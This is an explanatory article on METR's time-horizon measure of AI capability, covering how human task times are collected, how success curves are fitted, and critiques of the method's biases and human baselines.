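# Human task-completion time as a scale for AI capability

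## What it means to measure AI by human working time

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the system is expected to complete at a stated success rate, most often 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Its 50% horizon is about four minutes, so it succeeds roughly half the time on software tasks that take an engineer four minutes. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which reported that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The chart of that growth has become one of the most quoted pieces of evidence about the speed of AI progress.

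### Why hours and not percentages

AI systems are usually measured with benchmarks, fixed sets of test problems on which a system scores a percentage. Scores on different benchmarks can't be compared directly, since 60% on a hard benchmark may be a greater achievement than 90% on an easy one. Within a few years, the best systems score close to the maximum on a benchmark, so it no longer distinguishes between them and researchers switch to a harder one. David Rein, a co-author of the METR paper, said in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026) that people who wanted to describe progress over many years had to judge informally how much harder the benchmarks of 2025 were than those of 2017. The project aimed to provide a common scale for plotting that progress.

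Human working time can serve as a common scale because it covers both a question that takes a person two seconds and a project that takes eight hours. This lets GPT-2, from 2019, and the far stronger Claude 3.7 appear on one chart. Readers also already have a sense of how much work an hour represents. Kwa and colleagues also criticize benchmarks because many consist of artificial problems, and because test-makers often pick problems that current AI systems fail at, which biases any comparison with people.

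Kwa and colleagues trace the idea to two 2020 reports by Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, who tried to forecast how much computation it would take to train AI with transformative effects. Their framework related that computation to the "effective horizon length" of the tasks such an AI would need to perform. In 2023 Richard Ngo proposed the "t-AGI", a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-month AGI, for instance, would outdo most experts who had a month of working hours. Ngo's proposal covered nearly all intellectual work but included no procedure for measuring it. METR supplied a procedure, but only for a collection of software and research tasks, and people still tend to read its results as if they applied to intellectual work in general.

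### From tasks to a number

The work begins with a suite of tasks. METR's original suite had 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and an automatic scorer. The shortest require a single decision, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, which takes a person about three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with the rules worked out from examples, takes about an hour. Making a program for testing trading strategies run much faster by writing custom code for graphics processors takes eight hours.

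METR later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, but by May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were still unreliable. The November 2026 update added tasks that should take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

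Next, METR pays skilled professionals, its "baseliners", to do the tasks and records how long they take. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one very slow person doesn't dominate the result. If there is no usable attempt, METR uses an estimate.

The AI system then tries each task several times, about eight in the original study, with the same instructions and tools as the baseliners. Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a graded score, METR set a pass mark that represents human performance. This gives a success rate for each task, which is generally high on short tasks and low on long ones but varies a lot between tasks of similar length.

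Through that scatter METR fits a success curve. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian, lightly simplified, it is:

log-odds of success = a − b · log₂(human time)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. The number a sets the system's overall level, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time human time doubles. Fitting the curve means finding the a and b that make the observed passes and failures most probable. METR also gives each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n, so that large families do not dominate the result.

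The 50% horizon is the human time at which the log-odds of success are zero, which is 2^(a/b). For any other success threshold p, the horizon is 2^((a − ln(p/(1−p)))/b).

Take an invented system with a = 4.2 and b = 0.6, and measure human time in minutes:

| Human time | log₂ of minutes | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 | 3.6 | 97% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 1.8 | 86% |
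| 64 minutes | 6 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 128 minutes | 7 | 0 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 8 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 1,024 minutes | 10 | −1.8 | 14% |

The 50% horizon is 2^(4.2/0.6) = 2^7 = 128 minutes, or a little over two hours. The 80% horizon is about 26 minutes, roughly a fifth as long, which is close to the ratio METR found for real systems. Suppose a successor has the same b but a = 4.8. Its 50% horizon is 256 minutes, twice as long, and its chance of success on the 128-minute tasks is 65%. The same improvement can therefore be described as a doubling of the horizon or as a rise from 50% to 65% in success on two-hour tasks, though the first description sounds much more dramatic.

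Curves of this shape come from item-response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests. Item-response theory estimates each question's difficulty from the pattern of who answers it correctly, and the resulting ability scores have no natural unit. METR instead bases difficulty on how long tasks take humans. Nguyen and Fithian call this anchoring of ability to an outside scale the key idea of the chart, and they point to a forerunner in the Lexile Framework for reading. The anchoring lets METR compute each system's horizon separately and express it in hours. However, if human time were a poor guide to how hard tasks are for AI systems, the formula would still produce a figure in hours, but it would mean very little.

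### What the number does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a human needs for a task, which measures the task's difficulty, and not to the time the AI spends on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates, reports that AI agents are several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an AI can replace at a 50% success rate.

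A model can succeed at tasks longer than its horizon and fail at shorter ones. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes in the original study but succeeded at several tasks that take people more than four hours. *METR Time Horizons*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the fitting procedure correctly but opens by wrongly describing the horizon as the longest task a model can complete. As an Epoch AI essay points out, the figure comes from fitting a curve and is not the minimum human time across all tasks. AI systems sometimes fail tasks that should be very easy, and METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling choices, found that such failures can noticeably distort the fitted curve.

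Much of the 50% success rate reflects the mix of tasks, because a model can succeed reliably on some tasks and fail reliably on others of similar length. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on around a third of them and failed every time on another third, while the outcome on the rest varied from run to run. Someone who knows what kind of task they have may therefore be able to predict the outcome far better than they could from the horizon alone.

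METR wants each task to be a coherent unit of work that nobody can trivially split. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one problem and finish within the hour. For the same reason, it does not count searching a ten-million-word text for a few odd sentences as a long task. Its model case of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

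This rule is easy to apply to an hour's work and much harder to apply to a month's. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, wonders in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) whether the concept starts to break down for tasks that take several weeks. People can't usefully split up the debugging of a single failing test, but they can divide a month-long software project fairly well, and they nearly always have to divide one that takes several years. Many large projects may therefore be bundles of shorter tasks, much as a school test with 100 questions is 100 tasks of 30 seconds each. On an extreme version of this view, an AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make headway on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others carrying out the pieces.

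Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed the calendar time a large team would need as a better guide to intrinsic difficulty. Whichever convention is used, the length of a very long task depends partly on what its designer counts as part of it, much more so than the length of a one-hour task does.

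Human time also leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by "hard", including how few people can do a task. Daniel Filan raised this objection with Rein by comparing multiplying 67 by 34 by hand with solving a simple differential equation. Each takes a couple of minutes for someone who knows how, but far fewer people know how to solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out. By the time of the interview, AI systems could answer olympiad mathematics questions that almost no one can, but they still often failed at errands not much harder than booking a flight. Measuring difficulty by how few people can do a task would miss that weakness. Rein said METR wants something closer to the number of actions a task requires, though he called that notion "mushy" and the whole area speculative. The choice is defensible, but it makes the horizon a measure of one aspect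 of difficulty, and only data can settle whether AI success mainly follows that aspect.

### Three claims behind the scale

The definition alone does not make horizons a good scale of AI capability. Up to three other conditions must also hold, depending on how the numbers will be used, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

Ranking AI systems is the least demanding use of horizons, since it requires only that they put the systems in the right order, but it can still go wrong. When METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparisons between systems are somewhat more reliable than individual estimates, because an unusually easy suite raises every system's horizon, but METR still sees little point in caring whether a new system is 10% or 20% ahead of the last. Success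 curves can also cross, in which case the ranking depends on the success threshold chosen. If the invented system above had a rival with a = 6.5 and b = 1, the rival's 50% horizon would be shorter, at about 91 minutes compared with 128, but its 80% horizon would be longer, at about 35 minutes compared with 26.

Claims of steady exponential progress usually also assume that equal ratios of human time represent equal gains in AI capability. Charts of horizons use a logarithmic axis, on which the step from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The standard formula makes the same assumption, since every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty, b. But a tenfold increase in the time people need could make tasks much harder for AI in one part of the range and barely harder in another. Nguyen and Fithian conclude from METR's own data that the step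 from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Measured horizons have still grown, because the fit doesn't use release dates, but it is doubtful that each doubling represents the same amount of progress.

Equal gains in ability would not imply equal gains in usefulness. METR argues that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can automate. An AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take more labor to fix.

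METR has never made the most ambitious claim about time horizons, which is that one number holds across different kinds of work. If it did, a system with a two-hour horizon could be expected to handle two-hour tasks in law or biology about as well as in programming. Kwa and colleagues caution that a horizon is always relative to a domain, a set of tasks, and the skill and context of the people being timed. METR's two-hour tasks take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knows the project might need much less time. METR expects a single system's horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. But a figure in hours doesn't show which domain it applies to, and people who repeat it often leave out the words "on software tasks".

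## Timing experiments: whose working hours set a task's length

The time a task takes depends on who does it. Someone who maintains a program may fix it in five minutes, while an equally skilled person who is new to the code may need more than an hour. To build its scale, METR had to choose which kind of worker to time and how to time them. Other choices would have moved every horizon on the chart, in some cases by a factor of ten or more.

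### How METR timed people

METR built its original suite from three collections of tasks and timed people differently on each. Outside contractors did the 97 tasks from HCAST, a set of software problems that take from a minute to 30 hours. Kwa and colleagues report that these contractors, called baseliners, had about five years' relevant experience on average and that most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents, and METR asked them to finish as quickly as possible. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating and threw out attempts in which someone had used a forbidden AI tool.

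METR timed its own employees on the 66 tasks that take under a minute. Its usual platform adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead, which is too much when a question takes two seconds to answer. METR therefore built a separate web page that started the clock after the general instructions and stopped it when the person answered, and collected three or four timings per question.

The remaining seven tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. METR gave contractors eight hours and told them to get the best score they could. It counts every RE-Bench task as an eight-hour task instead of measuring how long each one takes. The pass mark for AI systems is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

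METR collected over 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the very short tasks, but only 286 of 558 attempts at the rest. In *Against the METR graph*, a hostile critique of these timings, Nathan Witkin calculates that this leaves about three successful attempts per HCAST task, many of them by the same people.

The recorded time includes more than work on the problem. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across all the recordings, people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to set up port forwarding.

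Pay may also have affected the times. According to Witkin, who quotes METR's paper on HCAST, contractors earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Anyone who succeeded received a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time people spent on the task, and the fastest person received the full rate times that average. Witkin thinks hourly pay is about the worst way to run a timing study, because slow work earns more. He argues that the speed bonus was too uncertain to offset this.

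The arithmetic is less clear than he suggests. Take a contractor on $75 an hour and a task that takes people four hours on average. An extra hour of dawdling earns her $75, but the speed bonus is $300, so dawdling pays only if it lowers her chance of being fastest by less than 25 percentage points. With about three successful people per task, she has a real chance of winning the bonus. She could also spend the hour on another task. Kwa and colleagues noticed something like this among their contractors, whom the scheme rewarded for guessing quickly or giving up early and moving to tasks where they expected to earn more. Nobody has measured whether the incentive to work slowly or the incentive to hurry was stronger.

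### Contractors and insiders

Familiarity with a project makes a much bigger difference than pay is likely to. To measure it, Kwa and colleagues took a handful of recent issues (requests for a fix or a small improvement) from one of METR's own code repositories. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took to resolve them, then gave the same issues to outside contractors. A maintainer scored each solution from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the code could go straight into the project. Both groups have times for four pieces of work:

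| Piece of work | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash when a program saves a chart | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1.0 |
| Part of a two-part issue (contractor did a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1.0 |
| Simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 0.75 |
| Change to a statistical resampling routine | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 0.25 |

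The last ratio is probably too low, since a score of 0.25 means the contractor's code still needed changes before anyone could use it.

The crash is a 5-minute task if we time a maintainer and an 81-minute task if we time a contractor. For the invented system from the previous section, with a = 4.2 and b = 0.6, the success curve predicts a 94% chance of success on a 5-minute task and a 60% chance on an 81-minute one. The same failure would therefore be surprising if we used the maintainer's time but ordinary if we used the contractor's. If insiders were 16 times faster on every task in the suite, using their times would reduce the system's horizon from 128 minutes to 8, even though it passed the same tasks.

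Kwa and colleagues ran three AI models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, on the same issues. The models did about as well as contractors' times would suggest, but worse than maintainers' times would. In the clearest case, adding comments to ten files took maintainers less than five minutes, but the models failed in all of about 30 attempts. Kwa and colleagues infer that horizons correspond better to the labor of a low-context worker than to that of a high-context one.

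A handful of issues from a single repository is weak evidence for that reading. The contractors and the models also struggled for different reasons. Contractors didn't know the tools, and asked what a program called DVC was or needed reminding what bootstrapping meant. The models had this background knowledge but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. These difficulties happened to produce similar results here, but might not on other work.

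METR designed its suite to need little context, so the gap between insiders and outsiders should be smaller on those tasks than in the repository. Some gap likely remains, and METR accepts that its times probably overstate how long an expert would need. Witkin gives the example of a model that can sometimes do a task that takes a contractor five hours but would take an engineer with the right expertise one hour. He argues that the five-hour figure misleads anyone who wants to know how much engineering labor the model can replace, which is true for an employer whose staff already know the code.

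### Skill, and help from AI

People with the same amount of context also differ in ability. Kwa and colleagues write that METR's contractors are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, so the recorded times are shorter than a typical engineer's would be. In its January 2026 note on limitations, METR adds that top engineers, such as employees of AI labs, would be faster still.

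In a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in late November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how time horizons would change if METR's times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one baseliner typically differs from another. Horizons moved by a factor of 2.3 either way. A reported horizon of five hours could then be anything from about two hours to eleven and a half, depending on whether the reference worker is a quick professional or a slow one.

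METR banned AI tools for people working on HCAST tasks but allowed them on RE-Bench. When a task's length is measured by timing people, AI assistance shortens the measured length. On RE-Bench, where the length is always eight hours, assistance instead raises the human score that AI systems have to match. Both effects make AI systems look less capable.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, randomly assigned people to work with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both Anthropic models. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, a task much like one in RE-Bench. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covers only one task, and it compares two assistants, so the gap between assisted and unassisted work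 could be larger.

If METR timed workers who used AI assistants, its measured task lengths would shrink every time a better assistant came out. An AI system's time horizon could halve between a test in March and another in November even if the system had not become any worse. Banning AI tools avoids this, but the reference workers then resemble actual programmers less and less.

### Failed attempts and averages

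METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts only, although nearly half of the attempts on its longer tasks failed. Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for excluding the failures. Estimating how the chance of success grows with time spent would take many more attempts per task than they could afford. Many people also failed for reasons that don't apply to AI systems. Some lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted.

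Dropping failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose one person finishes a task in two hours, another in three, and a third gives up after six. METR's method takes the geometric mean of two and three, about 2.4 hours. But the third attempt shows that the task takes at least one qualified person more than six hours. Even if that person had finished at six hours, the geometric mean of all three times would be 3.3 hours, 35% higher.

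Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with incomplete waiting times, can make use of failed attempts. It treats a failure after X hours as evidence that the task takes longer than X, so someone who quits after a full day affects the estimate much more than someone who quits after ten minutes. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, METR's horizons rose by 28–47%. That is probably closer to an upper limit than to a best guess, because it gives full weight to people whose skills didn't suit the task. The bias is worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed.

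The choice of average has a similar effect. Completion times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), so a few people take far longer than the rest. For times of one, two and nine hours, the arithmetic mean is four hours and the geometric mean is 2.6. METR estimates that using arithmetic means would make the average task lengths in its data, and hence its horizons, about 25% longer. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicts AI success better. An employer planning a budget would want the arithmetic mean, since labor costs rise in proportion to hours worked.

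Both conventions make AI systems look weaker than the alternatives would. Timing people who don't know the project makes the systems look stronger, and by a much larger factor. Critics and defenders who list only the choices that support their side give an incomplete account.

### Tasks that nobody timed

METR relied on researchers' estimates of human time for 21 HCAST tasks, about one in eight of the tasks in the original suite. Researchers based the estimates on how long similar tasks had taken and on trial runs by people checking that a task worked. The estimates can change later. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, it revised the human time for 26 of the tasks it kept, about one in six.

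Estimates are far more common among long tasks. The enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of them, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. So in the range where the best systems of 2026 are tested, the scale depends mostly on experts' judgment of how long a person would take. Cotra cites this as one reason not to take recent figures literally. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was around 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66.

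Much of the shortage is due to cost. At $100 an hour, three successful attempts at a 40-hour task cost $12,000 before bonuses, and if half the attempts fail, the total may be nearly twice that. METR's original scheme paid people for at most eight hours per task, so a contractor who needed twelve had little reason to continue. Any successes on such a task would tend to come from unusually fast workers. Realistic long tasks are also hard to score by computer, which means paying a second expert to read the result.

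Kwa and colleagues ran a small check of experts' time estimates using SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of issues from public software projects. The benchmark's creators had annotators sort the issues by how long they would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors, who hadn't had those hours, took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four issues that the annotators had put at under 15 minutes. They took between two and three hours on two issues that the annotators had put at one to four hours. The labels were about right for the longer issues but often much too short for the easy ones, at least for a newcomer to the code.

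An error like this distorts the trend in time horizons as well as their level. Weaker models pass only easy issues, so labels that are too short for those issues lower their horizons but hardly change those of stronger models. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 8.6 minutes on METR's tasks but only 1.2 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. The horizons for o1 were 39 and 51 minutes, respectively. As a result, horizons appeared to double about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 143 days on METR's tasks for models from the same period.

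*WeirdML Time Horizons* uses time estimates from AI models because the WeirdML benchmark's creator had no money to pay people. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 estimated how long a median AI researcher without AI assistance would need to reach each of five scores on each of the benchmark's 17 unusual machine-learning problems. The models received a full description of the task and of the imagined researcher's equipment, along with samples of code that had reached various scores.

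The models' estimates often differed widely, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The benchmark's creator wrote down his own guesses for three of the problems before looking at the models' estimates. His guesses were lower by a factor of three for the easiest score and by a factor of eight for the hardest. He suspects the models underestimate human ingenuity on jobs that supposedly take weeks, where a person might simulate extra data or just label it by hand.

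Using the models' time estimates, Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 38 hours on WeirdML, and horizons double every 4.8 months. Adjusting the estimates to match the creator's own guesses shortens horizons by a factor of three to eight but only lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months. He advises against reading much into the absolute numbers, "given that we know no actual human completion times for these tasks". The doubling time is similar to METR's, which is mildly reassuring, but a trend based entirely on AI estimates can't validate METR's, which is based partly on human estimates.

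### Does the growth rate survive?

METR's standard answer to these concerns is that the speed at which horizons grow matters much more than the exact horizon of any one model. If every task is really half as long as recorded, every horizon halves but the doubling time stays the same.

Errors in recorded task lengths don't affect the growth rate if they have the same proportional size at every length. To see why, suppose that the right length for a task recorded at t minutes is c·tᵏ, where c and k are constants. A recorded horizon h then becomes c·hᵏ, whose logarithm is log c + k·log h. The constant c moves the whole chart up or down, and k multiplies its slope, so the corrected doubling time is the recorded one divided by k. If the proportional error is the same at every length, k is 1 and the doubling time doesn't change. If METR overstates long tasks by a larger proportion than short ones,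 k is below 1 and real progress is slower than the chart suggests. If it understates long tasks by a larger proportion, k is above 1 and progress is faster.

Replacing the annotators' times with the contractors' for the six SWE-bench issues gives an exponent k of about 0.4, which lengthens the doubling time from 70 days to about 170. That is longer than the 143 days on METR's own suite, but six issues are too few to estimate k precisely.

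Witkin argues that METR's errors are of the harmful kind, mainly because contractors often worked outside their specialty. He says a specialist couldn't do a very short task much faster, but might do a long one in far less time. Timing a larger random sample of engineers would then narrow the range of task lengths and lengthen the doubling time. He adds that AI models may have memorized some answers. Of the 35 HCAST task families he could identify in METR's suite, 11 had public solutions online. Memorized answers affect AI success rather than human time, but they would also distort the curve if they were more common at some task lengths than at others.

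The few available measurements point against the squeezing argument, though it is reasonable. In METR's repository, knowing the code saved proportionally more time on the five-minute jobs than on the twenty-minute one. On SWE-bench, annotators estimated times for an engineer who knows the code a little. Their estimates were far shorter than the contractors' times on easy issues, but barely shorter on long ones. If that pattern holds generally, timing better-informed people would make AI progress look faster. Excluding the fixed time spent reading instructions would have the same effect, because that time inflates short tasks the most. These data don't cover tasks of a day or more, where Witkin's specialists would have the most room to save time.

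Witkin also objects that METR's published margins of error leave out uncertainty about the human times, which he expects to be enormous. METR had partly tested this. Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task's length by a random factor, based on how much real baseline times vary, and found little change in their forecast of when horizons would reach a month. ErnestScribbler later carried the uncertainty from small samples, failed attempts and estimated lengths through the whole calculation. The confidence intervals on individual horizons widened by 14%, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Random error in the human times is therefore a modest problem. Witkin further claims that no one can calculate proper intervals when the same person has done several tasks. That is too strong, since statisticians routinely handle repeated measurements of this kind.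 He has a better case when he says that no such calculation can correct for a biased sample.

METR did not comment on Witkin's article before publication, though it concedes several of the same points in its January note. A reader commented at Transformer, which published the article, that the graph clearly contains some signal and that Witkin should make a testable prediction about what a better-paid or better-chosen sample would show. Witkin answered that people should learn nothing from the graph except that AI is getting better at software engineering, which everyone already knew. That is hard to reconcile with the size of the effect. Measured horizons grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a factor of more than 3,000, and none of the errors that he or anyone else has documented is close to that large.

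METR also relies on a wide range of task lengths. They span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that grows with task length would not change the long-run doubling time much. If METR overstates its longest tasks by a factor of two relative to its shortest, an estimated doubling time of 7 months should be about 7.6 months.

The long-run trend is fairly safe from timing errors, but estimates of recent progress are much less so because they cover a narrower range of task lengths. If the same twofold error occurs between recorded lengths of 1 hour and 16 hours, k falls to 0.75 and a doubling time of 4 months becomes 5.3 months. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised the concern within the organization that, because most of the longer tasks have no baselines, a consistent error in estimating their lengths could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

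The way METR assigned tasks may have caused such an error. It tried to match people to suitable tasks, and if the strongest baseliners got the hardest ones, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short relative to those for easy tasks. For a worker of constant ability, task lengths would then span a wider range than METR's figures show, and the estimated rate of AI progress would be higher. ErnestScribbler identifies this as the only bias that could change the doubling time and that he could not test, and he has asked METR for the data needed to check it.

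## Whether people have a time horizon of their own

METR recorded whether its baseliners passed each task and how long they took, so it can fit a success curve to people as it does to AI systems. Kwa and colleagues did this and got a 50% horizon of about 90 minutes, shorter than o3's 110 minutes. They think the human figure is far too low, so they reject the literal reading that AI had overtaken experienced professionals by the first half of 2025. The right figure is hard to determine, but any forecast of when AI will reach a "human" horizon depends on it.

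### How often people failed

People nearly always passed the tasks under a minute, though METR had dropped five of its 71 draft tasks after more than one person failed them. They succeeded in about half of their attempts at the longer tasks, or 62% if we use the smaller total of about 460 attempts that Kwa and colleagues give elsewhere in the paper. All the tasks were possible, since at least one person had completed each of them, though sometimes that person was a METR employee whose attempt didn't count as a baseline.

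A forum post, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, gives the slopes of METR's fitted curves for people and for two AI models. Together with the 50% horizons (98 minutes for people, on the post's figures), the slopes are enough to work out the predicted success rate at any length:

| Task length | METR's baseliners | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 86% | 85% |
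| 1 hour | 57% | 67% | 71% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% | 51% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 16% | 33% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 7% | 3% | 11% |

METR paid people for at most eight hours per task, so the human figures in the last two rows come mostly from extending the curve. The first row is odd because the curve implies that experienced professionals fail one 15-minute task in four. Many of the failures probably came from mismatched skills or the incentive to give up early rather than from difficulty.

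### People on both axes

Even with perfectly motivated people, a human horizon would be hard to interpret, because human attempts determine both the task's length and the success rate. Suppose ten people try a task, and three finish in two hours while seven give up. Under METR's method, this is a two-hour task with a human success rate of 30%. If the seven had instead kept going and each finished in eight hours, the geometric mean of all ten times would be 5.3 hours, making this a 5.3-hour task with a human success rate of 100%. The task and the people's ability are the same in both cases. When an AI system gives up on a task, by contrast, its success rate falls but the task's length stays the same.

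The time limit matters as much as persistence. Completion times are roughly log-normal, so a task's geometric mean time is close to its median. If everyone were able and willing to do an eight-hour task, about half would finish it within eight hours. People's horizon would then roughly equal their time limit, whether that was eight hours or 16. Kwa and colleagues expected something like this but found a horizon of an hour and a half. The AI systems faced no comparable limit, since METR let them use enough computation for their success rates to level off.

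Time limits are a problem in other studies too. Nadgir (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found that AI roughly doubled the speed at which people reproduced research results. The true speed-up was probably larger, because a fifth of the attempts without AI hit the time limit. Nobody knows how long those people would have needed, or whether they would have succeeded.

### Where the human and AI curves cross

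*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes to drop the fixed success threshold and compare AI with people at every task length. The new measure is the length at which the two success curves cross. In the notation used earlier, with a and b for the AI system and aₕ and bₕ for people, it is:

crossing point = 2^((a − aₕ)/(b − bₕ))

GPT-5 is more reliable than METR's baseliners on tasks shorter than its crossing point of 269 minutes, or about four and a half hours, and less reliable on longer ones. Its 50% horizon is only 137 minutes.

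The best argument for the proposal is that fixed thresholds are unrelated to what people achieve. If METR's baseliners would finish 7% of month-long tasks, it is strange to require AI to finish 50% before calling it human-level on those tasks. (The post gives the human figure as 3%, which matches a month of 720 hours, counted around the clock, rather than 167 working hours.) Success also tends to fall with task length for both people and AI, so perhaps no system could meet a fixed threshold at every length.

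Progress looks much faster when measured by the crossing point, which doubled every 1.9 months, than by the 50% horizon, which doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. If both trends continued, AI would reach a one-month crossing point in December 2026 and a one-month 50% horizon in November 2030.

However, most of the difference comes from the formula, which divides by b − bₕ, the gap between the AI slope and the human slope. The crossing point becomes very large as that gap closes. GPT-5's slope differs from people's by about 0.2, and Claude Opus 4.5's by about 0.02. As a result, Opus 4.5 has a crossing point of 444 billion minutes, or roughly 840,000 years, compared with 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model. Predicted success rates rose much less between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, from 67% to 71% on one-hour tasks and from 16% to 33% on 16-hour tasks. The 1.9-month figure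 therefore doesn't mean that AI ability is growing three or four times as fast as METR reports.

The post warns against taking the 444 billion literally and recalculates it under the plausible assumption that more motivated people would pass 50% of 16-hour tasks, rather than the 22% on METR's curve. Opus 4.5's crossing point then falls by a factor of about 12 billion, to 35.9 minutes. This is slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.4 minutes, so the order of the two models reverses.

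Even this test may overstate AI's performance relative to people's, because it still puts people's failure rate on 15-minute tasks above one in six. If motivated people passed 90% of 15-minute tasks and 50% of 16-hour tasks, they would outperform Opus 4.5 at every task length in METR's suite, and there would be no crossing point.

The post also fits a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a particular date. On this curve, AI passes METR's baseliners at every task length on 2 September 2026. If people could pass 80% of 16-hour tasks, the date would move only to 16 April 2027. Both dates depend on the assumption that the curve is hyperbolic. The statistical case for that assumption leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and, as the post acknowledges, is sensitive to which models are included. Extending the trend in slopes alone gives a date around 2029.

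The September date has now passed. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, more than 25 times the baseliners' horizon. But in the same METR update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Outperforming METR's baseliners on its software tasks is much easier than matching people at research.

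### How success declines on longer tasks

The crossing point is so sensitive partly because it depends on how quickly people's success rate declines compared with AI's. In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, asked what METR's human curve would look like if people had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. A success rate of 50% at an hour and a half would fall to 25% at three hours and about 6% at twelve, but the recorded human rate at twelve hours was above 20%. AI systems seemed to follow the constant-risk pattern more closely, which might mean that people are better at correcting their mistakes.

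A more mundane explanation, also from Ord, is that METR's human curve mixes people of different ability. Suppose everyone fails at a constant rate, but half of the baseliners have a 50% chance of getting through 30 minutes of work and the other half have a 50% chance of getting through nine hours. As a group they pass 51% of 90-minute tasks and 20% of 12-hour tasks, which is very close to the human data, even though nobody in the example recovers from mistakes. Each AI curve describes a single system, so differences in ability can't produce this effect there, though mixing easy and hard tasks can.

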